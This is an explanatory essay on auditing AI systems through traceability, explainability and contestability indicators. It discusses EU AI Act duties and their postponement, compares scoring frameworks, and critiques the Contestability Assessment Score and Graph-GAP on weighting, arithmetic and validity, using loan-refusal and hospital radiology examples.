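# Auditing AI systems by traceability, explainability and contestability: what the indicators can and cannot show

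## How governance principles become things an auditor can check

An audit uses evidence to check whether an AI system meets a requirement set beforehand. Many such requirements begin as broad principles. In 2019, for instance, an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines calling for auditability, explanations suited to the person receiving them, and accessible redress. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes that group's work as the groundwork for the EU's later law on AI. Before an auditor can check a principle of this kind, someone has to turn it into something to look for, and usually something to count.

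Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €15,000 loan. A scoring system that the bank bought from a software company rates her below the cut-off. A loan officer confirms the result, and the bank sends her a refusal letter. She doesn't know that the bank's file lists her monthly income as €2,100 instead of the €3,100 she earns. She wants to know what happened, why, and whether anyone can put it right.

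Traceability is the degree to which someone can use records to reconstruct the data, model version, steps and people that led to an output. Here, that means having records that show the income figure entered, the model version running that day, the cut-off in force and the officer's name.

Explainability is the degree to which the bank can give the reasons for the output in a form that a particular audience can understand and use. The audience matters because an engineer can work with a list of numerical weights and the applicant probably can't. Faithfulness is a separate property, which is whether the explanation describes what the model computed. If the letter gives a short employment history as the reason but the model marked the applicant down for her income, the letter may be clear and still be unfaithful.

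Contestability, which some frameworks call challengeability, is the degree to which people affected by a decision can dispute it and have it corrected if it is wrong. For the applicant, this means being able to show her payslips to someone who has the authority to change the decision.

A bank can do well on one of traceability, explainability and contestability and badly on the others. Its records might be complete but show the wrong income for an applicant. It might explain a refusal well but have no procedure for reversing it. Accountability needs all three, at least under the definition that Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) adopt in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, in which an agent must justify its conduct to a forum that supervises, asks questions and passes judgment. The forum has little to ask about without records, and its judgment has no effect if it cannot change anything.

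### From principle to evidence

The route from a principle to something checkable usually has four steps: principle, criterion, indicator, evidence. Traceability can serve as the example.

The principle that decisions made with AI must be traceable does not specify how far back they should be traceable or by whom.

A criterion makes a principle more specific. For example, Statement 4 of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to "provide end-to-end auditability" and suggests that this may include logs that record the system version, any change to how the system operates, who made the change, under what authority and why. A bank might adapt this into a rule that it must keep, for every lending decision, the input data, the model version and the name of the person who confirmed the result.

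An indicator is a defined quantity or graded question that serves as a sign of whether the principle is met. *Statement 4* does not define one or set a score. For the bank, one possible indicator is the share of refusals, in a random sample of 200 from the past year, for which an auditor can recover all three items. If the auditor can do this for 188 refusals, the score is 94%. Someone has to choose a threshold to determine whether that is a pass.

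The evidence is whatever the auditor looked at to get that number: the log entries, the register of model versions and the officers' sign-offs for those 200 files.

A guide to monitoring AI systems after release from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, describes how a company can automate the later steps. One component captures data from the running system, another stores the resulting indicators, a third sends an alert when an indicator leaves its pre-set range, and an interface lets staff investigate. The guide gives an invented example in which an AI system evaluates employees for promotion. The indicator for one input, ethnic group, moves well away from its historical average, and the monitoring system emails the team responsible. The team discovers that the historical data make employees of a certain ethnicity or gender less likely to be promoted than colleagues with similar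 qualifications. The indicator detected the shift in the input, but people had to find the discrimination.

Indicators can be a good deal more elaborate. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes an "Explainability Debt Score" that begins by grading each explanation of each decision:

Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Confidence is roughly how much of the variation in the model's prediction a few top-ranked inputs account for. Agreement is how similarly two standard explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, rank the inputs. Stability is how similar the explanations of similar decisions remain over time. Q is a composite score, a weighted combination of several indicators, and the weights are a judgment about what matters. It does not measure whether a customer understood the explanation. The debt score is the share of sampled decisions whose best available explanation has a Q below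 a threshold the organisation sets. Pathak reports a score of 0.23 for a fraud-detection system on the day its auditors arrived, meaning that 23% of sampled decisions lacked an explanation of the required standard.

### Audits and the people who do them

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. The thing being audited is auditable if the data, logs and documents an auditor would need exist and are accessible. If a bank deletes its logs every thirty days, no auditor can audit last year's refusals. Assurance is broader than either and means giving people who were not present justified confidence in a claim. An audit is one way to do this, alongside testing, inspection and certification.

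Who does the checking also varies. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself, as when the bank's own risk team reviews the scoring system. In a second-party check, the examiner has a commercial relationship that gives it a stake in the result, as when the bank inspects the software company it buys from. Some writers on AI also count consultants hired by the audited company as second parties. A third-party check comes from someone independent of both sides, such as a regulator or an outside researcher. The word "independent" in the definition of an audit is slightly at odds with Verma and colleagues' use of "internal audit" for work by an organisation's own team.

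Internal validation and external verification differ in how much they prove. In internal validation, the people who built or run a system or an indicator check it with their own data and thresholds, as when the software company tests its scoring system on its own past applicants and declares it accurate. External verification requires an independent party who chooses the tests and has enough access to reproduce or refute the claim. A regulator who reads forty loan files chosen by the bank has carried out a third-party check, but not external verification.

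So what an auditor can check depends largely on the access level, meaning what the auditor is allowed to see. With outputs alone, an auditor can submit made-up loan applications and compare the answers. With documents, the auditor can also read the logs and the bank's procedures. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can rerun the woman's application with the correct income and see whether the answer changes.

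A score can lack reliability or construct validity. It is reliable if repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. If two auditors take the same 200 refusals and one finds complete records for 94% while the other finds them for 71%, the indicator is unreliable, probably because nobody defined "complete". A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. The bank might report an "explainability score" of 94% because 94% of refused applicants received a letter with reasons in it. Auditors could count the letters and agree on that figure, but they would learn very little from it about whether the reasons were true.

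### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, turns much of this into legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include credit assessment systems, as the National Law Review notes, so the Act covers the loan in the example. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Here the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

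Article 12, on record-keeping, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, and the deployer's own monitoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the article adds a minimum list: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring. A draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has headings for the same kinds of event and also a separate, itemised part for biometric systems. A bank and its auditor could therefore disagree in good faith about whether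 the log must hold enough to reconstruct a particular credit refusal.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a design transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, together with instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of the Act's high-risk requirements, counts sixteen requirements in this article, fourteen of which specify what the instructions must contain. All of this information goes to the bank, and the article gives nothing to the woman with the refusal letter. Verma and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe a technique for achieving explainability. Whoever designs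 the indicator therefore has to decide what counts as explainability.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to monitor the system while it is in use and to disregard or override its output. It is meant to address dangers such as automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine's answer) and the lack of a workable way to intervene. The article is aimed at cases like that of a loan officer who confirms every score in four seconds.

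Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that deployers base on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer what the European Commission's *Article 86* page calls "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has its own rules on automated decisions.

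Article 86 entitles her to an explanation, but it doesn't oblige the bank to look at her payslips or reverse its decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for consumers to challenge a decision effectively, which is a sensible reading of the article's purpose. Still, of the three properties, contestability has the least support in these four articles.

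### When the duties apply

Article 86, not Article 13, covers the explanation of individual decisions, and the deployer must provide it. Pathak attributes this duty to Article 13, writing that high-risk systems must explain individual decisions on demand to a regulator or an affected person. Pathak also writes that this requirement took effect when enforcement of Article 13 began on 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators moved that original date shortly before it arrived.

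The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It amends Article 113 so that Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain those articles, apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product-safety legislation in Annex I. According to the recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a policy research group, shows the same two dates.

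Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. But the legislators also postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that make a system "high-risk". The European Commission told member states in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect. The slides concerned the draft, which would have let the Commission trigger the rules earlier than the final text does, but the adopted regulation postpones the same section, so the reasoning still applies.

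| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | Credit scoring (Annex III) | AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Provider, deployer, authorities | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 13, information | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, through the design | Deployer's staff, people affected | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
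| 86, explanation | Deployer | Person affected | In force since 2 August 2026, without practical effect before 2 December 2027 | Not covered |

Some systems will remain exempt even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. According to a recital, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit may keep selling the same type and model with no additional obligations. A software company that sells its first copy of a scoring system in November 2027 could still be selling that design to banks in 2030. The exemption covers "this Regulation" as a whole, so the applicant's right under Article 86 seems not to apply to these systems either. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) warned while the amendments were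 still under negotiation that some of the most sensitive uses could stay outside the law permanently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age, but private banks have no such deadline.

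## The case for indicators: a principle that is scored can be enforced

By 2020, governments, companies and researchers had published well over a hundred sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Nearly all called for privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, but it was unclear what a company had to do to comply. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), by a German group of engineers, philosophers and social scientists, argues that this vagueness makes such guidelines hard to enforce. A watchdog can't show that a company has broken a rule if nobody has specified what counts as breaking it.

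If a rule requires the bank in the loan example to keep "appropriate" records, the bank and its auditor can argue indefinitely about whether it has complied. Under a rule that at least 95% of sampled refusals must have complete records, a bank at 94% has failed. If the bank thinks the threshold is unfair, it has to say so and defend a different one.

Scores also let people compare systems. VDE (2022), the German electrical engineering association that co-led the group, took the energy labels on household appliances as its model. A fridge buyer can read the label without knowing how a compressor works. Similarly, a bank choosing between scoring systems could rule out any with a transparency grade below B. The group expects vendors to compete for good grades once customers look for them.

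An organisation can detect change by repeating a measurement. If the share of a bank's refusals with complete records falls from 94% in March to 80% in June, the bank knows roughly when something went wrong. NIST's *Measure*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations set acceptable limits for a system, plan what to do if it exceeds them, and compare its performance before and after release. Separate indicators also help to locate a fault. If a bank scores poorly for logging but well for explanations, it should check its database before rewriting its letters.

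Finally, a regulator can attach legal consequences to a grade. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed sorting uses of AI into five classes, according to how much harm they could do and how far people depend on the decision. Uses in class 0 would need no rating, and AI would be banned from those in class 4, which includes autonomous weapons. For the classes in between, a regulator might set minimum grades, such as a B on every value for class 2. A program that predicts reoffending would have the same grade wherever it was used, but the law could put parole hearings in a higher class than planning support after release, and so require a better grade for them.

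The group accepts that choosing an indicator is a value judgment, which raises the worry that grades disguise such judgments as measurements. In the group's example, people who drink from a lake want little phosphate in it, while people who fish there want more, because phosphate feeds the food chain. No phosphate level is correct until someone decides whose interests come first. Someone will make that decision with or without an indicator, but an indicator at least puts it in writing. The group warns that a purely procedural approach to ethics moves such decisions into internal committees that outsiders often can't observe, and that it invites "fig leaf behaviour" from vendors with large compliance departments. Having the decision in writing is probably the best argument for indicators, because even if the first version is bad, people can criticise the published threshold and replace it.

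### The main designs

The AI Ethics Impact Group's own model is called VCIO, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables. It goes from principle to evidence by nearly the same route described earlier, and an observable is the graded answer to an indicator's question. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a detailed VDE specification, which grades transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability each from A to G. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, the foundation that led the original group together with VDE, stresses that the proposed label is more nuanced than a yes/no seal.

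The grades are specific. For explainability, a system earns an A if it has an interface with details of how it makes decisions and people can understand its logic as a whole. It earns a B if they can understand only the reasons for individual outputs, a D if only experts can use the explanations after the fact, and a G if no method of interpreting it is known. For traceability, the top grade requires enough information to reconstruct easily which software and hardware components made up the system at any time in its life. A system gets a B if this is possible only at releases and similar milestones. Hallensleben, who chaired the European standards committee for AI at the time, presented the model in *Operationalising Trust* (2023) as the basis for a trust standard and label.

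IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering organisation IEEE, starts with the audience. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise its five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale. For end users it runs as follows:

- Level 0: no transparency.
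- Level 1: general information about how the system works.
- Level 2: the same information in interactive form.
- Level 3: answers to "why?" questions about specific cases.
- Level 4: answers to "what if?" questions.
- Level 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

With level 3 access, the loan applicant could ask why the bank refused her. With level 4, she could ask what would happen if she earned €3,100 a month, and the answer might lead her to the mistake in her file. The accident investigators' scale is closer to traceability, since it calls for an event recorder like an aircraft's black box. A system can therefore do well for one audience and badly for another, and the standard scores each audience separately.

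Winikoff and colleagues go further and avoid numbers altogether. Their scoresheet for explainability has tick boxes, a few multiple-choice answers and no total. When they filled it in for ChatGPT as a travel adviser, ChatGPT did surprisingly well on the range of questions it could answer, but they found no information on steps to ensure that its explanations matched its actual reasons. Averaging the two results could have hidden the second. So far only the three researchers have used the scoresheet, so nobody knows whether other assessors would tick the same boxes.

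Singapore's AI Verify combines checks on a company's procedures with technical tests of its system. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws on it, 40 academic studies and other documents to compile measures for accountability. It distinguishes process metrics (whether an organisation follows a certain procedure), resource metrics (whether it has the tools the procedure needs) and product metrics (whether the procedure produces the documents or other results it should). For the bank, these might be a procedure for reviewing disputed refusals, software for tracking the disputes, and a written decision on each one. The catalogue has eleven process metrics, and most of its measures are yes/no questions, which Xia and colleagues call an initial step. Two auditors will usually agree on a yes/no answer, but a bank can truthfully answer that it follows a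 review procedure whether each review takes a week or a year.

NIST's guidance has no score. The Measure function of its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers testing and monitoring, leaves the choice of metrics to the organisation. NIST recommends starting with the most significant risks, recording which metrics the organisation considered but didn't use, and documenting any risk it will not or cannot measure, with the reason. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The record of unmeasured risks helps prevent people from treating a good score as a complete assessment. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update this guidance afterwards, so the details may change.

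Contestability gets less attention than traceability or explainability. According to the *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), most frameworks for responsible AI do not explicitly address it, and others cover it under transparency or fairness. Designers therefore have little guidance on building systems that people can challenge.

### The Contestability Assessment Score

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, try to fill this gap with a composite score that runs from 0 to 1. It is a good test of the case for indicators because it combines traceability, explainability and contestability in a single number, with a published questionnaire, published weights and worked examples. An organisation answers the questionnaire about its own system. The calculation then divides the score for each of eight properties by the maximum for that property,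 multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up:

CAS = sum of (weight × score ÷ maximum score)

The main worked example is a deep learning system that helps hospital radiologists read chest X-rays. It predicts whether disease is present and highlights the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

| Property | What earns full marks | Weight | Radiology score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
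| Explainability | The model is explainable by design | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | End users can challenge decisions, as well as experts | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | Logs are detailed, accessible, kept long enough, openly documented and include errors | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | Any safeguard is present | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | Developers regularly improve the system in response to feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
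| Auditing | An independent outsider audits the system | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | Ten features, such as free appeals, deadlines and support in several languages | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | Users strongly agree with ten favourable statements about the explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

The weights are a matter of judgment, like those in Pathak's Explainability Debt Score. Moreira and colleagues first ranked the properties, partly by importance and partly by which ones depend on others. They ranked explainability first because they think people need to understand a decision before they can challenge it. They then chose one set of weights that fits this ranking and adds up to 1.

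The table's breakdown is useful because it shows that the hospital has almost none of the ten features that make a challenge easy, that only insiders audit the system and that the logs need improvement. Moreira and colleagues recommend two groups of changes. The "highly feasible" ones, which include a formal appeals process and telling patients about their rights, would raise the score to 0.622. The "moderately feasible" ones, which include external audits and wider access to the logs, would raise it to 0.927. Together, the breakdown and recommendations provide roughly what supporters of indicators promise: a starting point, a list of faults and a way to measure progress.

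### What a score of 0.551 means for a patient

The system's total for contestability is more than half of the available points, even though patients at this hospital have no channel for challenging its result and the hospital doesn't tell them that they have a right to. Many of them would find the highlighted images hard to interpret anyway.

Part of the reason is the scale for openness, which gives a system one point out of two if only experts can challenge it. The hospital's clinicians can, and this helps patients because a radiologist may catch a mistake. But the hospital gets the point even though a patient who thinks the radiologist and the system are both wrong has no way to object.

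The scale for safeguards is even cruder, with only two values, 0 and 1. Moreira and colleagues call the hospital's safeguards "minimal" but give them full marks, so they contribute 0.120, twice as much as openness. It is also unclear what this property covers. The main text of the paper defines it as protection against retaliation or harm when someone challenges a decision, while the questionnaire covers mechanisms that prevent harmful decisions. Two careful assessors could therefore give the same system different scores, depending on which definition they used.

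The weights matter even more. Explainability and explanation quality together carry 0.37, while openness and ease of contestation carry 0.19. A system that earned full marks on everything else but gave nobody any way to challenge it would still get a contestability score of 1 − 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.81. Moreira and colleagues write that "without contestability, explanations remain passive information", which is hard to reconcile with a formula that lets explanations make up for the lack of any way to challenge the system.

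The weights would also give the hospital an odd incentive, since a manager with a target to meet would buy a new model before setting up an appeals desk. The "highly feasible" package includes formal appeals, but its score for openness stays at 1. Ease of contestation rises from 2 to 5, which adds 0.021, and better use of feedback adds the remaining 0.050 of the improvement. Replacing the model with one that is explainable by design would add 0.150, about seven times the gain from easier contestation.

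The improved case also contains a mistake. The "moderately feasible" column gives openness a score of 1 out of 2 but counts it as 0.120, where the formula gives 0.060. Either the score is right and the total should be 0.867 instead of 0.927, or the contribution is right and the score should be 2. The difference matters because a 1 means that only experts can challenge the system, while a 2 means that patients can too. A reader can't tell from the table whether patients at the improved hospital can challenge the system.

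Comparison was supposed to be one of the main benefits of scoring, and a second worked example lets us try it. In this example, a bank uses a black-box model to approve or refuse personal loans. Applicants can appeal online for free and a separate internal team reviews the appeals, though the process is slow and only in English. Moreira and colleagues give the bank 1 out of 2 for openness because only applicants can bring a challenge. The hospital got the same score because only clinicians can. Under the questionnaire, a system that end users can challenge should get a 2.

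The bank's printed total is 0.44, but its entries add up to 0.513. Either way it ranks below the hospital, although the people it affects can appeal and the hospital's patients can't. With 2 out of 2 for openness, the bank would score 0.573 and the order would be reversed. In a third example, a news recommendation system, the printed total is 0.32, but the entries add up to 0.376. Anyone can find these errors with simple arithmetic because the weights and entries are public, but nobody could check an ethics committee's verdict that a system was "reasonably contestable" in the same way.

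The score also leaves out whether challenges succeed. This is surprising, because the formal definition in the same paper includes it:

Contestability = α × (explanations allow a challenge) + β × (a challenge can change something) + γ × (lowest success rate for any group)

The first two terms are conditions that a system either meets or doesn't, and α, β and γ are weights. The conditions require every group of stakeholders to have an explanation it can act on and at least one case in which its challenge can lead to a correction or a wider change. The third term is the lowest success rate of any group. If patients count as stakeholders, the radiology system fails both conditions. If someone who can't bring a challenge has a success rate of zero, the third term is also zero. On these assumptions, the system scores 0 under the definition and 0.551 under the score meant to put it into practice.

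One of the ten features under ease of contestation is whether users can see statistics on past challenges, which is the closest the questionnaire comes to measuring success rates. Publishing these statistics adds 0.007 to the score. A bank that publishes them gets the same credit whether it rejects every appeal or corrects all its mistakes.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

Most of these problems come from adding the scores. In a weighted sum, a high score on one property compensates for a low score on another. One alternative is to take the minimum, so that a system's overall score is that of its worst property. Another is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight. Low scores reduce a geometric mean more sharply than they reduce a weighted sum, and a single zero makes the result zero.

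The table applies all three methods to the examples, using the published scores for each property and recalculating the totals.

| System | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, as scored | 0.551 | 0.521 | 0.20 |
| Hospital, with openness and ease of contestation set to zero because patients have no channel | 0.477 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital after the "highly feasible" changes | 0.622 | 0.595 | 0.50 |
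| Hospital after the "moderately feasible" changes, with openness at 1 of 2 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.50 |
| Bank, as scored | 0.513 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaginary system with no channel and full marks elsewhere | 0.810 | 0 | 0 |

A geometric mean corrects the imaginary system's result but hardly changes the hospital's. The hospital has no zeros because it gets half marks for a channel that patients can't use. A different method of combining scores can help only if the scores are right. Once an assessor scores openness and ease from the patient's point of view, the geometric mean and the minimum both fall to zero, while the weighted sum is still 0.477.

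These methods also have drawbacks. Both give the bank zero because it doesn't use appeals to improve its model. That is a failing, but it doesn't mean that applicants can't challenge a refusal. The minimum also gives the hospital 0.50 after either package of changes, so the external audits and the explainable model in the harder package would not raise its score.

In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group considered whether a good score on one indicator should offset a bad score on another. School marks are averaged, so a B in one maths test makes up for a D in another. In water quality ratings, a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. The group recommended the second approach, with minimum requirements for each grade, because it regards every indicator as a necessary condition. If a company checks its system for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds, good marks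 for checking shouldn't make up for the failure to act. The group admitted that a vendor with an overall B would have little reason to improve any single indicator further, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grade for vendors that do.

The 2022 specification went back to averaging. It converts grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6, averages the indicators under each criterion, rounds the result and then does the same with the criteria under each value. As a safeguard, it allows "negative anchor" indicators. If one of these gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G. But Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't mark any transparency or accountability indicators as negative anchors.

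Accountability has three criteria, one of which consists of two questions: whether there is a channel for feedback and information about the system, and how easy it is to use. Suppose a product has no such channel and gets a G for both questions, but has perfect grades on the other two criteria. The average is (0 + 6 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2, which is a C. A buyer who saw a C for accountability would probably not guess that there was nobody to contact. Making the channel a negative anchor wouldn't solve this, because anchors work only within a criterion and the specification still averages the three criteria. To prevent this, a missing channel would have to limit the grade for accountability as a whole.

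A rule of that kind seems better than any of the three pure methods. An assessor would first ask whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it and whether someone has the authority to change it. If either answer is no, the system fails. If both are yes, the assessor can average the scores for everything else, so the bank's failure to learn from appeals would lower its score but not reduce it to zero. Someone still has to decide which conditions are essential, and people will disagree about some of them, but it is hard to call a system contestable if the people it affects have no way to challenge its decisions.

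Moreira and colleagues answer criticism of this kind by saying that users of the score can add properties or choose different weights, provided they keep the order of priority. With the existing eight properties, changing the weights can't fix the problem unless the order changes too. Explainability must weigh more than openness, which must weigh the same as traceability and safeguards. Adaptivity and auditing must weigh less than these, and ease of contestation and explanation quality less again. If openness has weight *a* and ease has weight *c*, the first four properties add up to more than 4*a* and the other four to more than 4*c*. All eight weights sum to 1, so *a* + *c* must be less than 0.25, and any permitted set of weights allows a system with no channel at all to score above 0.75.

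In their other, more persuasive reply, they present the score as a way to diagnose shortcomings and guide improvements, and acknowledge that it relies on subjective assessments and may not work equally well in every field. They suggest that later versions could automate some of the assessment and give the people affected a say in the weights. The eight separate scores are useful to a hospital that wants to know what to fix, even if the total is misleading, and the accompanying written assessment states that patients have no formal appeal.

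But Moreira and colleagues also recommend the score for benchmarking systems against one another and bringing them into line with regulation, uses that rely much more on the total. A regulator that required a score of at least 0.5 would approve the hospital. It would reject the bank on the printed total of 0.44 but approve it on the correct sum of 0.513. The regulator would do better to ignore the total and require 2 out of 2 for openness, which the hospital could meet only by letting its patients challenge a result.

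## The validity objection: a consistent score may measure the wrong thing

A hospital that let patients challenge its AI system's results would get the top score for contestability even if nobody read the challenges. The indicator measures whether a procedure exists, but a patient or regulator who sees the score will probably take it as evidence that the procedure works.

The bank could have the same problem if it measures human oversight by the share of refusals that a loan officer has signed. That share is 100% because the software won't send a refusal letter without a signature, and it would still be 100% if the officers stopped reading the files.

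Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from mismatches between what a system is meant to measure and what it actually measures. In one of their examples, US healthcare providers use models to choose the patients with the greatest needs for extra care, but many of these models predict future costs instead. Black patients had cost the system less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care. When Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, they found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Better billing data would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to measure.

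### What evidence an indicator would need

Psychologists and education researchers have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence, and they test their measures in several ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the same tests to evaluations of AI agents. Content validity is whether an indicator covers the whole property or only the part that is easy to count. Criterion validity is whether the score tracks an outside result that matters, such as how a system performs in real use. Evidence of both supports the broader claim of construct validity, which is that the score measures what it is named after. Researchers also check that a score agrees with measures of related things (convergent evidence) and doesn't track measures of unrelated things (discriminant evidence).

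For the bank's sign-off rate, the evidence might look like this:

| Type of evidence | Question | What the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the indicator cover everything that oversight involves? | Measures of whether officers understand the output, have time to check it and have the authority to overrule it, as well as whether they sign |
| Criterion | Does a higher score go with better results? | A test with deliberate mistakes planted in the files, in which branches with higher scores catch more of them |
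| Convergent | Does the score agree with other sound measures of oversight? | A second review of the same files by experienced lenders, with similar findings |
| Discriminant | Does the score follow something else instead? | Proof that a branch can't raise its score just by installing software that blocks unsigned letters |

The sign-off rate fails on criterion validity immediately. If every branch scores 100%, nobody can use the score to tell which branches catch mistakes.

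Collecting more signatures wouldn't help. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, express the general problem with a short formula. Let *o* be what the records show and *z* the hidden fact that an auditor cares about, in this case whether the officer really considered the file:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The bank's logs determine p(o), the pattern of signatures, but without further assumptions they don't restrict q(z | o), the chance that an officer considered a file with a given record. A bank with careful officers and a bank with careless ones can therefore produce identical logs, and reading ten years of logs instead of one doesn't help an auditor tell which bank it is. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as the planted mistakes.

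These tests are demanding, but some measures do well on them. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and causes visible damage, and researchers compared the software's answers with ophthalmologists' judgments. Few governance indicators can be checked against expert judgment in this way. Even with these advantages, the researchers would need more evidence before relying on the software to guide treatment in a particular clinic.

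### Graph-GAP: near-perfect agreement about what?

Graph-GAP is a good test of the validity objection because Meng (2026) published figures for both its reliability and its validity. The method is designed to find which requirements in a policy document are furthest from being something an auditor could check. Meng's *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* applies it to UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, which sets out ten requirements on subjects such as safety, privacy and transparency.

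Meng's software extracted 353 sentences from the guidance and scored each from 1 (a tiny gap) to 5 (an enormous one) on four dimensions. These were evidence (E), the mechanism linking a risk to harm and to a control (M), governance arrangements such as responsibility and redress (G), and indicators (K). The overall score is their average:

GapScore = 0.25E + 0.25M + 0.25G + 0.25K

A separate readiness score, from 0 to 5, estimates how easily existing tools and organisations could put a requirement into practice. The gap was largest for transparency, accountability and explainability, which UNICEF treats as one requirement (4.50), and smallest for child safety (3.66).

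Three coders scored every sentence, and Meng measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The results ranged from 0.932 for evidence to 1.0 for mechanism, far above Meng's minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work.

But the coders were three versions of one set of rules, with strict, moderate and loose thresholds. In the sample of 20 sentences for which Meng published scores, the coders differed in only 12 of 100 comparisons across the four dimensions and readiness. They always differed by a single point, and the loose version never gave a higher score than the strict one. The alphas therefore show that moving the thresholds hardly changes the scores, but not whether a children's rights lawyer who read the same guidance would find the same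 gaps. Mukundan and colleagues warn that several indicators can agree because they share a bias, and coders that share their rules are an extreme case.

Meng warns against "artificially inflated consistency" from similar algorithms and lists adding genuinely different coders as a future step. The paper also rates its own quality at 93 out of 100, with 8.7 out of 10 for reliability.

The GapScore may partly measure how UNICEF's writers divided their material into sentences, because coders score each sentence separately. One sentence in the sample reads "It is critical that the entire value chain is considered to be rights-based." All three coders gave it 0 for readiness, 4 for evidence and 5 for everything else. A single sentence like this is unlikely to name a regulator, a complaints procedure and a metric, though the next paragraph might. Scoring sentences separately therefore makes large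 gaps almost inevitable.

Meng tested criterion validity by comparing the scores with how often each of the ten requirements came up in sentences about auditing, evaluation, documentation and accountability in three other texts: NIST's risk management framework, the EU AI Act and a Europol report on cybercrime. The correlation with this frequency was 0.214 for readiness and 0.395 for the GapScore. Squaring these figures shows that the scores share about 5% and 16% of their variation with the frequency. With only ten requirements, the correlations are also very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly −0.48 to 0.74 for readiness and from −0.31 to 0.82 for the GapScore, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or negative. Meng calls the correlations relatively weak and the evidence exploratory.

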